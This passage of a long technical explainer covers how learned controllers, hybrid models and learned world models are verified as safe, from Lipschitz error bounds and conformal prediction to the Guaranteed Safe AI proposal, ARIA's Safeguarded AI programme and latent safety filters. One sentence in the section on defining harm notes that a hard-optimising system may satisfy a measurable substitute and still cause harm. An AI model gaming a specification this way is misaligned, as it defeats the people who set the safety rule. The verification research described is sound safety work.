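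Harapanahalli and colleagues avoid long horizons by proving contraction, meaning that any two trajectories move closer together, as in the one-line plant. They trained a controller together with a second network that defines how to measure distance, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. The certified region covers positions within 10 metres of the centre, speeds up to 5 m/s along each axis and tilts up to 22.5°. Inside it, the measured distance between two trajectories shrinks by at least 10% per second.

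The final check covers every combination of signs for the ten states, or 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases for each part of the region. The six quadrotors have 72 states, which would require about 5 × 10²¹ cases, too many for this check. The proof also doesn't show that the drone stays in the region, and it doesn't limit the commands to what the motors can deliver. In simulation, some trajectories left the region, but the controller brought them back.

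### Controllers that fail the check

An engineer whose controller fails verification can add the counterexamples to the training data and train again. This may take many rounds, and the resulting network may still be hard to verify. Certified training puts the verifier's bounds into the training loss, so the network learns to satisfy the property and to be easy to bound. Li and colleagues report that, for a simplified quadrotor that moves in only two dimensions, a controller trained this way took a fifth as long to verify as one trained on counterexamples.

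Another option is to repair only the faulty part of the controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, software that does this for controllers that divide the state space into small cells and use one fixed command in each. When the check fails, ReachECO looks for a safe command at the last step before the violation. If there is none, it moves back one step and tries again, because the mistake may have come earlier, as in the weak-motor example. It then changes the commands only in the affected cells.

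The main test was a cruise controller that must keep a car from hitting the one in front. The model has only two state variables, distance and relative speed. All five trained controllers failed the first check, and ReachECO repaired each one and proved it safe for all future time. On a smaller version of the task, checking and repair took 163 seconds on average when the software was given only the definition of a collision, and 3 seconds when it was also given every state from which even full braking comes too late.

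A second car controller caused no accidents in 1,000 simulated runs but failed the check, which found a possible violation after three steps. Kresse and colleagues repaired it in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. They cannot tell whether the violation was real but too rare to appear in simulation, or whether the bounds were too loose. The repaired controller is provably safe for the model in either case. Their method works only on controllers with cells. They name higher-dimensional plants as the main remaining challenge.

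### Which plant does the proof cover?

These proofs all concern the model that the engineer supplied. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees for planning with a learned model hold for that model. They also ran their planner on a real robot arm that pushed a T-shaped block. This test shows that the planner is fast enough to use, but it does not extend the proof to the real block. Xie and Alanwar's certificates cover a discrete-time version of the plant, so even a proof about the original differential equation needs an extra error term.

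The software can allow for model error if someone states how large it may be. In the one-line plant, the engineer can add a second input w, limited to ±0.1, to represent the unknown force. The next state is then 0.5x + w, and the software checks every combination of x and w. Li and colleagues give a Lyapunov condition that allows for a bounded disturbance like w.

Published benchmarks often allow for very little difference between the model and the real system. The FABRIC tests assume that the car's acceleration differs from the model by at most 0.0001 and that the aircraft follows its equations exactly. A real aircraft would not, so the three-hour computation proves nothing about one until someone establishes a realistic error bound and repeats the check with it.

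## How is the gap between the model and the real plant bounded?

These proofs need a bound on the model's error at every state, which the usual measure of model quality, average error on held-out data, does not provide. Suppose a network predicts the unknown force d in the one-line plant, and the controller subtracts the prediction. The network's error is 0.01 over 99.9% of the safe range ±0.5, and 0.5 in a narrow strip that makes up the rest. The average error is only about 0.0105, and a test on 1,000 random states has a 37% chance of missing the strip. But the error in the strip is twice the 0.25 that the safety proof for this plant allows. The controller may also bring the plant back to the strip repeatedly, because it does not visit states at random.

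A longer test makes the average error more reliable but does not bound the worst-case error. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024) notes that Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, converts the test error into a probabilistic bound on the true mean squared error, which is still an average.

In *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*, Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that the solver's step size affected how accurately a hybrid model predicted the course of an epidemic, even when training losses were similar. They trace the gap between the loss a model reaches and the best possible loss to four causes: the limited size of the network, the solver's finite steps, the finite data, and training that stops short of the best weights. More training does not guarantee that the last part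 shrinks to zero. Even a near-optimal loss does not show that the model has recovered the plant's dynamics.

### Covering the whole range with measurements

A worst-case bound has to say something about the points between the measurements. Let e(x) be the size of the model's error at x, where x lists everything that affects the error, including the commands. Divide the range into cubic cells of side h and measure the error at the centre of each. In n dimensions, no point of a cell lies farther from the centre than half the diagonal, h·√n/2. If e changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

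largest error ≤ largest measured error + L·h·√n/2.

If the measurements themselves can be off by up to c, the bound rises by c.

With two inputs that each range from 0 to 1, L = 1, h = 0.1 and a largest measured error of 0.05, there are 100 cells and the bound is 0.05 + 0.07 = 0.12. With twelve inputs, the same spacing gives 10¹² cells, and measuring them all would take 32 years at a thousand measurements a second. The bound is also looser, at 0.05 + 0.17 = 0.22, because the corners of a twelve-dimensional cube are farther from its centre. Bringing it back to 0.12 would need nearly 5 × 10¹⁶ cells.

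Each measurement also requires someone to start the plant in a chosen state. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) conclude in their survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, that these methods mainly suit simulators. But a simulator is another model, so a bound measured against it doesn't cover the gap between the simulator and the plant.

### Where does the Lipschitz constant come from?

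L is the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the plant and the model, and it is at most the sum of their individual Lipschitz constants. Spectral normalization limits the model's constant but gives no information about the plant's. Even if measurements taken 0.1 apart all show an unknown force of zero, a force whose slope can be as steep as 10 could reach 0.5 halfway between two of them.

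Data alone cannot establish an upper bound on L, because the steepest slope between any two measurements is only a lower bound. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) explains that the estimates become exact only as the data grow without limit, and that a finite data set gives a value with a confidence level. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes a known constant for the plant and justifies this by citing methods that estimate it from data. If the constant comes from such an estimate, the guarantee is no more certain than the estimate. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) acknowledges that a method that needs a valid constant is not completely model-free.

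An example in Basu, Dey and Jagtap (2025), *Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems*, shows how an estimate can fail. They apply the covering argument directly to a stability condition, which holds everywhere if its worst sampled value plus L times the covering radius is at most zero. Their first plant, which they treat as unknown, has one state between 0 and 0.5 and follows

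x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.01·(u(k) − √x(k)).

The covering radius is 0.000177, so even this single state needs about 1,400 samples. The check then passes narrowly, with −0.0008 + 4.264 × 0.000177 ≈ −0.00005. The value 4.264 relies on an estimate that the plant's Lipschitz constant with respect to x is 1. But the true slope is 1 − 0.005/√x, whose magnitude grows without bound as x approaches zero. At x = 0.000001, the slope is already −4. Its magnitude exceeds 1 only when x is below 0.00000625, a range far narrower than the gap between samples. The proof therefore rests on a false assumption about the plant, although the plant may well be stable.

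### What the known equations contribute

A mechanistic part can make the remaining error smoother. If L falls from 1 to 0.2, the cells can be five times as wide for the same bound. The number of cells then falls from 100 to 4 with two inputs, and from 10¹² to 4,096 with twelve.

The equations can also reduce the number of inputs. Suppose rigid-body mechanics explains a drone's motion except for one force, which depends only on height and vertical speed. Engineers then need to cover two dimensions instead of twelve. This relies on the physical assumption that nothing else affects the force, which they can test by repeating a measurement at the same height and vertical speed but a different tilt.

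Drgoňa and colleagues describe an ecosystem model with a similar structure. Known equations cover each species' own growth, and networks learn only how pairs of species affect each other, so each network has two inputs regardless of the number of species. Twelve species form 66 pairs, so if biologists can study each pair alone, testing 100 cells per pair takes 6,600 experiments.

A bad split between physics and network can remove this advantage. Take the earlier split of the one-line plant into 3x and −1.8x. Adding the Lipschitz constants of the missing part and of the network that fits it gives a bound of 1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6 on the Lipschitz constant of the error, even though the complete model has no error.

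Other knowledge about the plant can replace L altogether. Samari and colleagues point to monotone systems, in which an ordering between two starting states persists over time. If engineers know that more heating never lowers a temperature, and they have measured 20 °C at one setting and 22 °C at a higher one, then every setting in between gives a temperature between those two, other things being equal. If the plant is linear, one noise-free experiment can determine the whole model as long as its commands are varied enough, and for twelve states and four commands it can be as short as 16 steps. In both cases the plant itself must have the property, not just the model.

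### Bounds from fewer samples

The main alternatives to covering need fewer samples, but each has an assumption of its own:

| Method | What engineers have to know or assume | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Covering | The plant's Lipschitz constant | A bound at every point of the range |
| Scenario approach | New cases arise in the same way as the samples | A bound that may fail on a small share of cases |
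| Conformal prediction | The next run is like the recorded runs | A bound on the next run, with a chosen probability |
| Gaussian process | A limit on the size and roughness of the unknown function | A bound at every point, with a chosen probability |
| Noise-bounded identification | Every term in the plant's equations, and a limit on the noise | A set of models that includes the plant |

The scenario approach starts from random samples. Suppose an engineer measures the error at N random states and notes the largest. More than 1% of states can have a larger error only if every sample missed them, and the probability of that is at most 0.99ᴺ. With 2,300 samples it is below one in ten billion, and the number of inputs makes no difference. If the engineer also fits m quantities to the samples, and the fitting problem is convex (free of false optima), Samari and colleagues give the rule

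N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + m),

where ε is the share of cases that may break the bound and β the probability that the claim itself is wrong. For m = 10, ε = 1% and the same β of one in ten billion, this gives about 6,600 samples.

Samari and colleagues warn that the remaining 1% can contain rare but critical violations, and removing it would take infinitely many samples. *Data-Driven Neural Certificate Synthesis* (Rickard, Abate and Margellos, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that serve as Lyapunov-like functions, whose training is not convex. It bounds the probability that such a function fails on a new trajectory, without the exponential growth of the covering argument. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee on systems with random disturbances. Its guarantees covering every state scaled to five dimensions, while its scenario version scaled to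 ten but left out a small set of states.

Conformal prediction can bound the model's error over a whole run. An engineer records 99 runs, notes the largest model error in each and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. There is then at least a 90% chance that the largest error in the next run will not exceed the 90th value. This holds for any plant and any model, as long as the next run takes place under the same conditions as the first 99, including the same controller.

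A Gaussian process is a statistical model that gives a prediction μ and a standard deviation σ at every point, with σ growing farther from the data. The bound is μ ± β·σ, where β is now a scaling factor. Engineers can derive a valid β from theory only if they know an upper limit on the estimated function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a number that reflects how large and how rough the function is.

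Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, criticize how these bounds are used in a popular family of algorithms, which tune a controller on a running plant and try only settings predicted to be safe. As far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretical β with a guess, usually 2, which voids the guarantee. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) tested β = 2 on 100 random functions and found violations of both the bounds and the safety limit, even in this relatively benign setting.

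Better formulas for β are now available, but Fiedler and colleagues currently see no way to derive the norm from engineering knowledge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) partly addresses this with a method that deliberately over-estimates the norm from data and has a statistical safety guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues prefer to base safety on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, because engineers can sometimes derive the constant from physics or a detailed simulation.

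### Keeping every model that fits the data

Noise-bounded identification uses known equations most directly. Suppose the one-line plant follows x(k+1) = a·x(k) + u(k), where a is unknown and each measurement of the next state is off by at most 0.01. At x = 0.5 with no command, the next state measures 0.605, so a lies between 1.19 and 1.23. At x = −0.4, again with no command, it measures −0.476, so a lies between 1.165 and 1.215. Only values from 1.19 to 1.215 fit both measurements. With u = −0.7x, each step then multiplies the state by a factor between 0.49 and 0.515, so the loop is stable for every model that fits the data, including the real plant.

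Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, apply this idea to neural controllers. They assume that the plant's equation is a weighted sum of known functions, such as x, x² and sin x, with unknown weights. The list can include unnecessary functions, but the assumption fails if a needed one is missing. They train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, and a solver then checks that the Lyapunov function decreases for every set of weights consistent with the data. For a simulated pendulum with two states, 50 noisy samples were enough. The other two plants had three states each, and their data had no noise.

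More data made the pendulum proof harder, although Hu and colleagues still succeeded with 1,000 samples. Their method sets one limit on the total noise in the experiment, and that limit grows with the number of samples. In the one-line example, each measurement has its own limit, so more data can only narrow the range. The pendulum proof also has a small gap near the target, where Hu and colleagues use the largest curvature found at densely sampled points instead of a proved maximum.

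### When a new controller changes the data

Engineers often record runs under an old controller, calculate a bound on the model's error from them, and use it as a safety margin in a new controller. But the new controller gives different commands and takes the plant to different states, where the model may be less accurate.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which adding a margin for model error causes the failure. The state x must not fall below zero. The model is dx/dt = u, but the plant follows dx/dt = −(1 + x)·u, so the model gets the direction of the response wrong. The old controller always gives u = −0.3, which raises x in the plant, and every recorded run is safe. For two-second runs that start between 0 and 1, the error bound that covers 90% of runs is about 1.34. The new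 controller adds this margin and sets u = 1.34 − 0.5x. According to the model, this pushes the state away from zero, but in the plant it pushes the state below zero, and the model's error exceeds the bound, in every run. A model with the right sign built in would have prevented this failure, but a new controller can also expose errors in the size of the response.

*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this problem endogenous distribution shift because the controller itself causes the change. It also occurs when people react to a machine. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of a pedestrian who behaves differently once the controller changes, so the recorded behaviour is out of date.

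Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose to change the controller gradually and collect new runs after each change. Suppose that raising or lowering the margin by one unit can increase the model's error by at most κ. The new margin r then has to satisfy

r ≥ q + κ·|r − r_old|,

where q is the bound from the latest runs. With q = 1.2, r_old = 1 and κ = 0.3, the smallest such margin is about 1.29. However, calculating κ requires the plant's Lipschitz constants, and the result grows exponentially with the length of the run.

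The method was tested in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, where the target was a bound that covered the model's error in 90% of runs. A bound calculated only once covered the error in 66.8% of runs. Recalculating it after each change, without the extra allowance, raised coverage to 87.2%, and the full method reached 99.8%. All three controllers stayed safe in every run, so an error that exceeds the bound invalidates the safety proof but does not necessarily cause an accident.

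Another approach gives more weight to old runs that resemble what the new controller will do. Each run's weight depends on how much more likely the run is under the new controller than under the old one. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these likelihood ratios are hard to evaluate when there are many variables. A third option keeps the new controller where the model is known to be accurate. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) searches for a "trusted domain", a region where the model's error stays below a chosen limit.

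A worst-case bound from the covering argument avoids this problem because it holds for any controller, as long as the states and commands stay inside the covered range.

### Checking the error while the plant runs

In the one-line plant, a monitor can calculate the most recent unknown force from the measurements, as the earlier controller did with gusts of wind, and raise an alarm if the force exceeds the assumed limit. But the alarm comes one step late. In the safety-filter example, an unexpected force moved the plant from 0.4 to 0.7, so a monitor would have raised the alarm only after the plant had passed its limit of 0.5.

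The filter has to leave room for the first sudden change before it happens. If the force can jump to 0.25 without warning, the filter has to keep 1.2x + u within ±0.25, just as it would without a monitor. The monitor therefore does not relax the requirement for sudden changes, although it can still trigger a shutdown or a repair before the next change.

Monitoring helps more when the error changes gradually. Suppose the last measured force was 0.08, the plant has since moved by 0.05, and the force has a Lipschitz constant L of 1. The next force is then at most 0.13. This calculation uses measurements only from where the plant has been, so it needs no grid and remains practical with twelve states. The bound still depends on L. If the force also drifts with time, as it does with wear, the bound also depends on a limit on the rate of drift.

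*MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems* (2025) uses a related check in a safety filter. At every step, the software changes each state variable slightly, recalculates the predicted motion and takes the resulting slopes as local Lipschitz constants. But a slope at one point can be much smaller than the largest slope nearby, and the paper leaves a global estimate to future work.

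Online adaptation updates the model during operation, so the old error bound no longer applies. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves safety for a controller that learns as it operates, but the proof again uses Lipschitz constants.

Noise-bounded identification adapts more safely because, as long as the plant does not change, each new measurement can only shrink the set of models that fit, so a proof that covered the whole set remains valid. New measurements can also contradict earlier ones. If the one-line plant later moves from 0.5 to 0.635 with no command, a would have to be between 1.25 and 1.29, which does not overlap with the earlier range of 1.19 to 1.215. Either the plant has changed, the noise has exceeded its limit or the equation lacks a term, and engineers cannot rely on the old proof until they find out which.

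## What replaces physics when a robot meets an open environment?

Deriving an error bound starts with listing everything that can affect the plant. The list is short for a bioreactor and manageable for a drone. Nobody can write one for a kitchen, where a cup may fall because the table is wet, a towel has caught on its handle, or a child has just run in.

An environment is open when engineers lack a fixed list of state variables, equations for the other people and objects in it, and a safety property written in measurable terms. Formal methods need all three. Manganaris and colleagues describe the standard formal model as a set of states, a set of actions, the possible transitions, and a function that lists which basic statements are true in each state. In their example, a robot patrols an office building. Its designers can forbid it to enter the conference room while the room is busy, because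 the building has five named rooms and "busy" is one of the listed statements.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) reviews methods that verify an agent while it learns. These methods assume an accurate model of whatever matters for safety, require fully known dynamics, or do not scale to large problems. Delgrange says such assumptions fail in open-ended settings.

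Failures in a home are often easy to see but hard to define. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the examples of coffee that overflows because a robot pours too fast and dishes that break because it pulls a mug from a cupboard too quickly. Anyone can recognise these failures in a photograph. But a formula to predict the broken dishes would need the shape and position of every dish and how each rests on the others.

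### What engineers still know about a household robot

The robot's own body is still a plant with known equations. Take a wheeled robot that drives at v = 1 m/s, needs t = 0.1 s to react and brakes at a = 2 m/s². It comes to rest after

v·t + v²/(2a) = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35 m,

which takes 0.6 seconds. A person who walks towards it at 1.6 m/s covers 0.96 m in that time. If the robot brakes whenever someone comes within 0.35 + 0.96 = 1.31 m, it is standing still before they meet. The argument needs no theory of what people want, because it covers every way of moving at up to 1.6 m/s.

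It does need some facts about the house. On a wet floor that halves the braking to 1 m/s², the distance rises to 2.36 m. The robot's sensors also have to detect the person. If a doorway 0.8 m ahead could hide someone, the same formula allows a speed of only about 0.6 m/s. Engineers can build in this caution, but it will make the robot slow.

Motor limits bound contact forces in a similar way. A joint that swings an arm horizontally with at most 20 N·m of torque can push steadily with at most 40 N at a point half a metre away, although a moving arm can hit harder. Whether 40 N is dangerous depends on what the arm is pushing, which could be a cupboard door or a pan of boiling water. If the robot is carrying coffee, the emergency stop that prevents a collision may cause a scald. The equations for the robot don't include the hazards of what it pushes or carries.

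### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general scheme for such cases, with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it does not. The guarantee holds relative to the world model and does not require anyone to understand the AI system's internals.

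The 17 authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, grade world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
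| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws |
| 5 | None, because the specification covers every possible world |

A sound abstraction may be coarse, but it includes every behavior the detailed laws allow, much like a computed reachable set that encloses the real one.

Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to mix levels, and a hybrid model does so by design. In the bioreactor, the mass balance is at about Level 3 because experts can audit it, while the network that supplies the growth rate is at Level 1. A proof is only as strong as the weakest part it uses. The limit on total biomass relies on the balance, the yield and the sign of the reaction, so it stays at Level 3. A claim about how fast the cells grow relies on the network, so it is at Level 1. For the household robot, the braking distance is at Level 3 and a learned prediction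 of spilled coffee is at Level 1.

The proposal treats people much as the braking rule does. It may be impossible to build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable, so the world model can instead specify a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. This keeps the model simple, but a set wide enough to include everything people do may leave the robot with no permitted action.

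Specifications and verifiers are each ranked on their own scale. The braking rule is a Level 3 specification, a hand-written rule for a limited property. A Level 7 specification would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts. Strong guarantees need a verifier from the top three levels. The least demanding of these is a test procedure that can measure how much of the state space it has not yet covered.

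### A learned driver with written rules

One of the worked examples in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal is a car in which networks perceive the road, predict traffic and plan the route. The specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ordered by priority. During the drive, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions, such as those about the weather, still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of rules that depends on weaker assumptions. This extends the Simplex idea of a simple backup controller to a setting where the assumptions can fail.

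The rules are easier to write because they apply to the whole car. Nobody can define by formula which images contain a pedestrian, but "the car does not hit a pedestrian" is a statement about positions. Proving that the car follows this rule still requires an assumption about how often the camera system misses people. Monitors also depend on detection, since a backup system that takes over on ice is useful only if something detects the ice.

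The corresponding outline for a household robot is much less detailed. Its specification requires "no harm" to humans, and its world model consists of home layouts, household tasks and the constraints on the robot. The outline doesn't formally define harm, though the paper refers to existing attempts to do so.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology "do not have anything like complete symbolic rule sets". In the discussion under the essay, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, replies that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary human experience. Each branch of engineering also has its own formal models, grounded in experiments and in those laws.

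Another commenter answers that the approximations leading from fundamental physics to engineering are "quite local and application-specific". Someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not predict the kinds of ice that form under pressure. The earlier models in chemistry and robotics support this point. Their equations are sound, but their values for yield, friction and heat loss came from measurements, and each value holds only over some range of conditions.

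Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies of their own. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

This guarantee is correct, but over long runs it requires a very small ε. With ε = 0.001 and 15 decisions a second, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37% after 1,000 steps, or just over a minute. A 99% guarantee for one hour would need ε below about one in five million. The real probability of safety may be much higher, because a wrong prediction does not always cause an accident, but the formula does not account for this.

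They also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably must be predicting the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a plan needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every route. Feedback can also correct errors as the plan is carried out, as it did for controllers with a poor forecast and the right gain. Their remaining reply is that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but it does not show that a useful guarantee is achievable.

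Biology is the hardest case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that one group of proposals calls for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

Defining harm is a separate problem that better physics would not solve. One commenter on the essay writes that a proof of harmlessness requires first knowing "all the ways in which the rest of the world might be negatively affected". Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is a vague concept with disputed cases. Engineers can substitute something measurable, such as contact force, but a system that optimises hard may satisfy the substitute and still cause harm. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest writing specifications for whole systems, making rules stricter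 than necessary, and using AI to help find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. Omohundro states a narrower aim of protecting infrastructure against AI attacks with systems that engineers have designed to be verifiable. For a robot, the equivalent would be to make the environment less open, for example by keeping people out of its path.

There is less disagreement about initial conditions. According to the essay, accurate data about them would be very hard to obtain, and Dalrymple and colleagues concede that even perfect physics would not be enough. For example, whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone cannot supply, so people have to infer them from data and allow for what remains unknown. Similarly, a household robot's cameras cannot see how the sweets lie inside an open bag.

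### A research programme changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this approach through a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis by Ammann (May 2026), recounts that the programme began in 2024 to show that advanced AI can work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

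ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) announced that the programme would no longer focus narrowly on controlling physical systems. General AI models had improved faster than expected, so a dedicated team to train specialised ones seemed less valuable. The agency moved £18 million from that work into tools for modelling and proof. It later cancelled a planned second funding round for applications in physical systems and chose cybersecurity as its first area of application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight new cybersecurity projects, with £22 million in total funding. First-round projects on physical systems continue to their scheduled end.

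Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. Dalrymple also mentions that results come sooner in information technology. These reasons do not include a finding that the physical world is impossible to model. The programme still lists energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials as possible applications, and it is developing a common language for models that mix physical dynamics, software and neural networks. But its main demonstrations before it ends in late 2027 will probably concern software and computer hardware, so the harder claim about open physical environments remains largely untested.

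### Safety filters inside a learned world model

Robotics researchers have built world models at Level 1. One neural network, the encoder, compresses camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network predicts how a command will change that list. The numbers need not correspond to positions, masses or anything else an engineer could measure.

Nakamura and colleagues use such a model for a safety filter. People label recorded images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns a score ℓ(z) that is positive for safe latent states z and negative for failures. The filter then calculates a value

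V(z) = min{ℓ(z), the largest V(z′) that any command can reach},

where z′ is the predicted next state. The equation comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for finding the states from which failure has become unavoidable.

Suppose a robot holds an open bag of sweets. The score is 1 when the bag is level, 0.5 when it is tipping and −1 after a spill. Once the bag is tipping, every command leads to a spill, so V = min(0.5, −1) = −1 although nothing has fallen out yet. When the bag is level, a fast lift tips it but a slow one keeps it level, so V = min(1, 1) = 1. The filter allows the slow lift. If someone commands a fast one, it predicts a state with a negative value and substitutes the safest available command.

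The method worked well in two simulated tests. In the first, a car had to avoid an obstacle, and the correct answer was known. A filter that used camera images and the car's heading kept the car safe for 240 of 250 starting states, compared with 246 for a similar filter that received the true state. In the second, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. The filter reduced toppling from 36% to 20% of runs and raised success from 64% to 80%.

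Nakamura and colleagues then trained a filter on 1,300 recordings of a real arm handling a bag of Skittles. They tested it with a controller that had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it often spilled Skittles when the bag was open. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill by 63.6%, but the arm still spilled in about a quarter of runs. These spills were much smaller, and in all but one, less than 5% of the bag was lost.

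These results are not a guarantee. The latent state on the real arm has 256 × 384 = 98,304 numbers, while the largest loop in the verification examples had 72 states. No software can solve the equation for V exactly at that size, so reinforcement learning approximates the solution. Even an exact solution would show only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world", as Nakamura and colleagues put it.

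A learned filter removes the need for a formula that defines failure. *AnySafe* (2025) also lets the user specify what to avoid by supplying an image of it while the robot is running. The specification is then as reliable as the network that compares images.

### When the learned model is wrong

Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the car's world model without right turns, the filter marked a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes the opposite error. The training data in that paper did not show what happens when a robot enters the failure region, and the model predicted that the robot would jump from there to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would allow the robot to enter.

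The encoder can also discard information that matters. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them alike. For example, a full kettle and an empty one may look the same to a camera, so the filter must either let the robot tilt both or stop it from tilting either. Designers can add safety labels when they train the world model, or train a separate encoder on those labels, but both remedies cover only the labelled hazards.

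In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested what happens when the dynamics change after training. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Three existing types of filter failed to prevent a collision. One of them compares the predictions of several networks and treats disagreement as a warning. In the slippery zone, the networks were what Cao and Bansal call "confidently wrong". They agreed with one another, so the filter gave no warning.

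The remedy is to check the predictions against the camera images. At each step, the software measures the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It calculates an allowance from recent distances, and the filter acts on the lowest V within that allowance of the next predicted state. In the slippery zone, the allowance grew and the filter steered the robot away in time.

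A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the researchers delayed the camera images by ten frames, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the next best filter. In a simulated task with similar disturbances, the filter that relies on disagreement had the fewest failures but often stalled the robot before it finished the task.

Cao and Bansal prove a theorem about how often the error exceeds the allowance. With the settings used in the real-arm test, it gives a probability of at least 75% that the error stays within the allowance in at least 55% of steps, minus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. This bound is far too weak to prove safety, and Cao and Bansal state that their method provides no formal safety guarantee. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter can break this assumption by intervening.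 Like any monitor, the method reacts only after the model has made an error.

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead adds possible disturbances to the predicted latent state, so that the filter accounts for more than one outcome. This resembles the bound δ on the unknown force in the one-line plant, but an engineer could hope to derive δ from a physical argument. A disturbance to a latent state has no units, so its size has to come from data.

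This is a reason to keep whatever physics is available. A braking rule stated in metres can run alongside a learned filter for spills. As long as the filter cannot override the brakes, the proof about braking still holds even if the filter makes errors.

### Accurate predictions and safe decisions

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works on how errors in a world model lead to unsafe decisions. It traces these errors through six stages, from data and observations to memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. In its example, a robot approaches an obstacle that has gone out of view, and the robot's internal state no longer includes it. The model predicts a clear path and the planner chooses it, both of which would be correct if that state were right. A delay then leaves too little time to stop.

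Planning also makes rare errors more likely to matter. Suppose a model misclassifies one in 1,000 unsafe actions as safe. A planner that compares 1,000 unsafe shortcuts will on average find one misclassified as safe, and will choose it if it looks fastest.

Different kinds of world model lose different information. Wang and colleagues note that models trained only to predict rewards may omit facts that matter for safety, and that video can look realistic while showing impossible physics. Models that predict which parts of 3D space will be occupied make distances explicit, so a braking rule could use their output directly. These models can still miss rare or hidden objects.

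A robot can use a world model to check whether its actions are safe as well as to plan them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action appear certified. The risk is greatest when the planner and the checker share a model, because the same error then affects both.

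Delgrange proposes to make the world model itself verifiable. For example, a robot might have to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting workers or other robots. As it learns, it would build a simplified model that a verifier can analyse, and estimate how far that model departs from the real warehouse in each area. If the robot has rarely used a shortcut, the model may predict that the route is safe because the data contain no forklifts there. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had more data.

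If someone blocks a corridor, a language model would write a new world model as a short program in a formal language, and the verifier would check it and return any counterexamples. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such programs could reach Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit them. One advantage of these programs is that people can read them.

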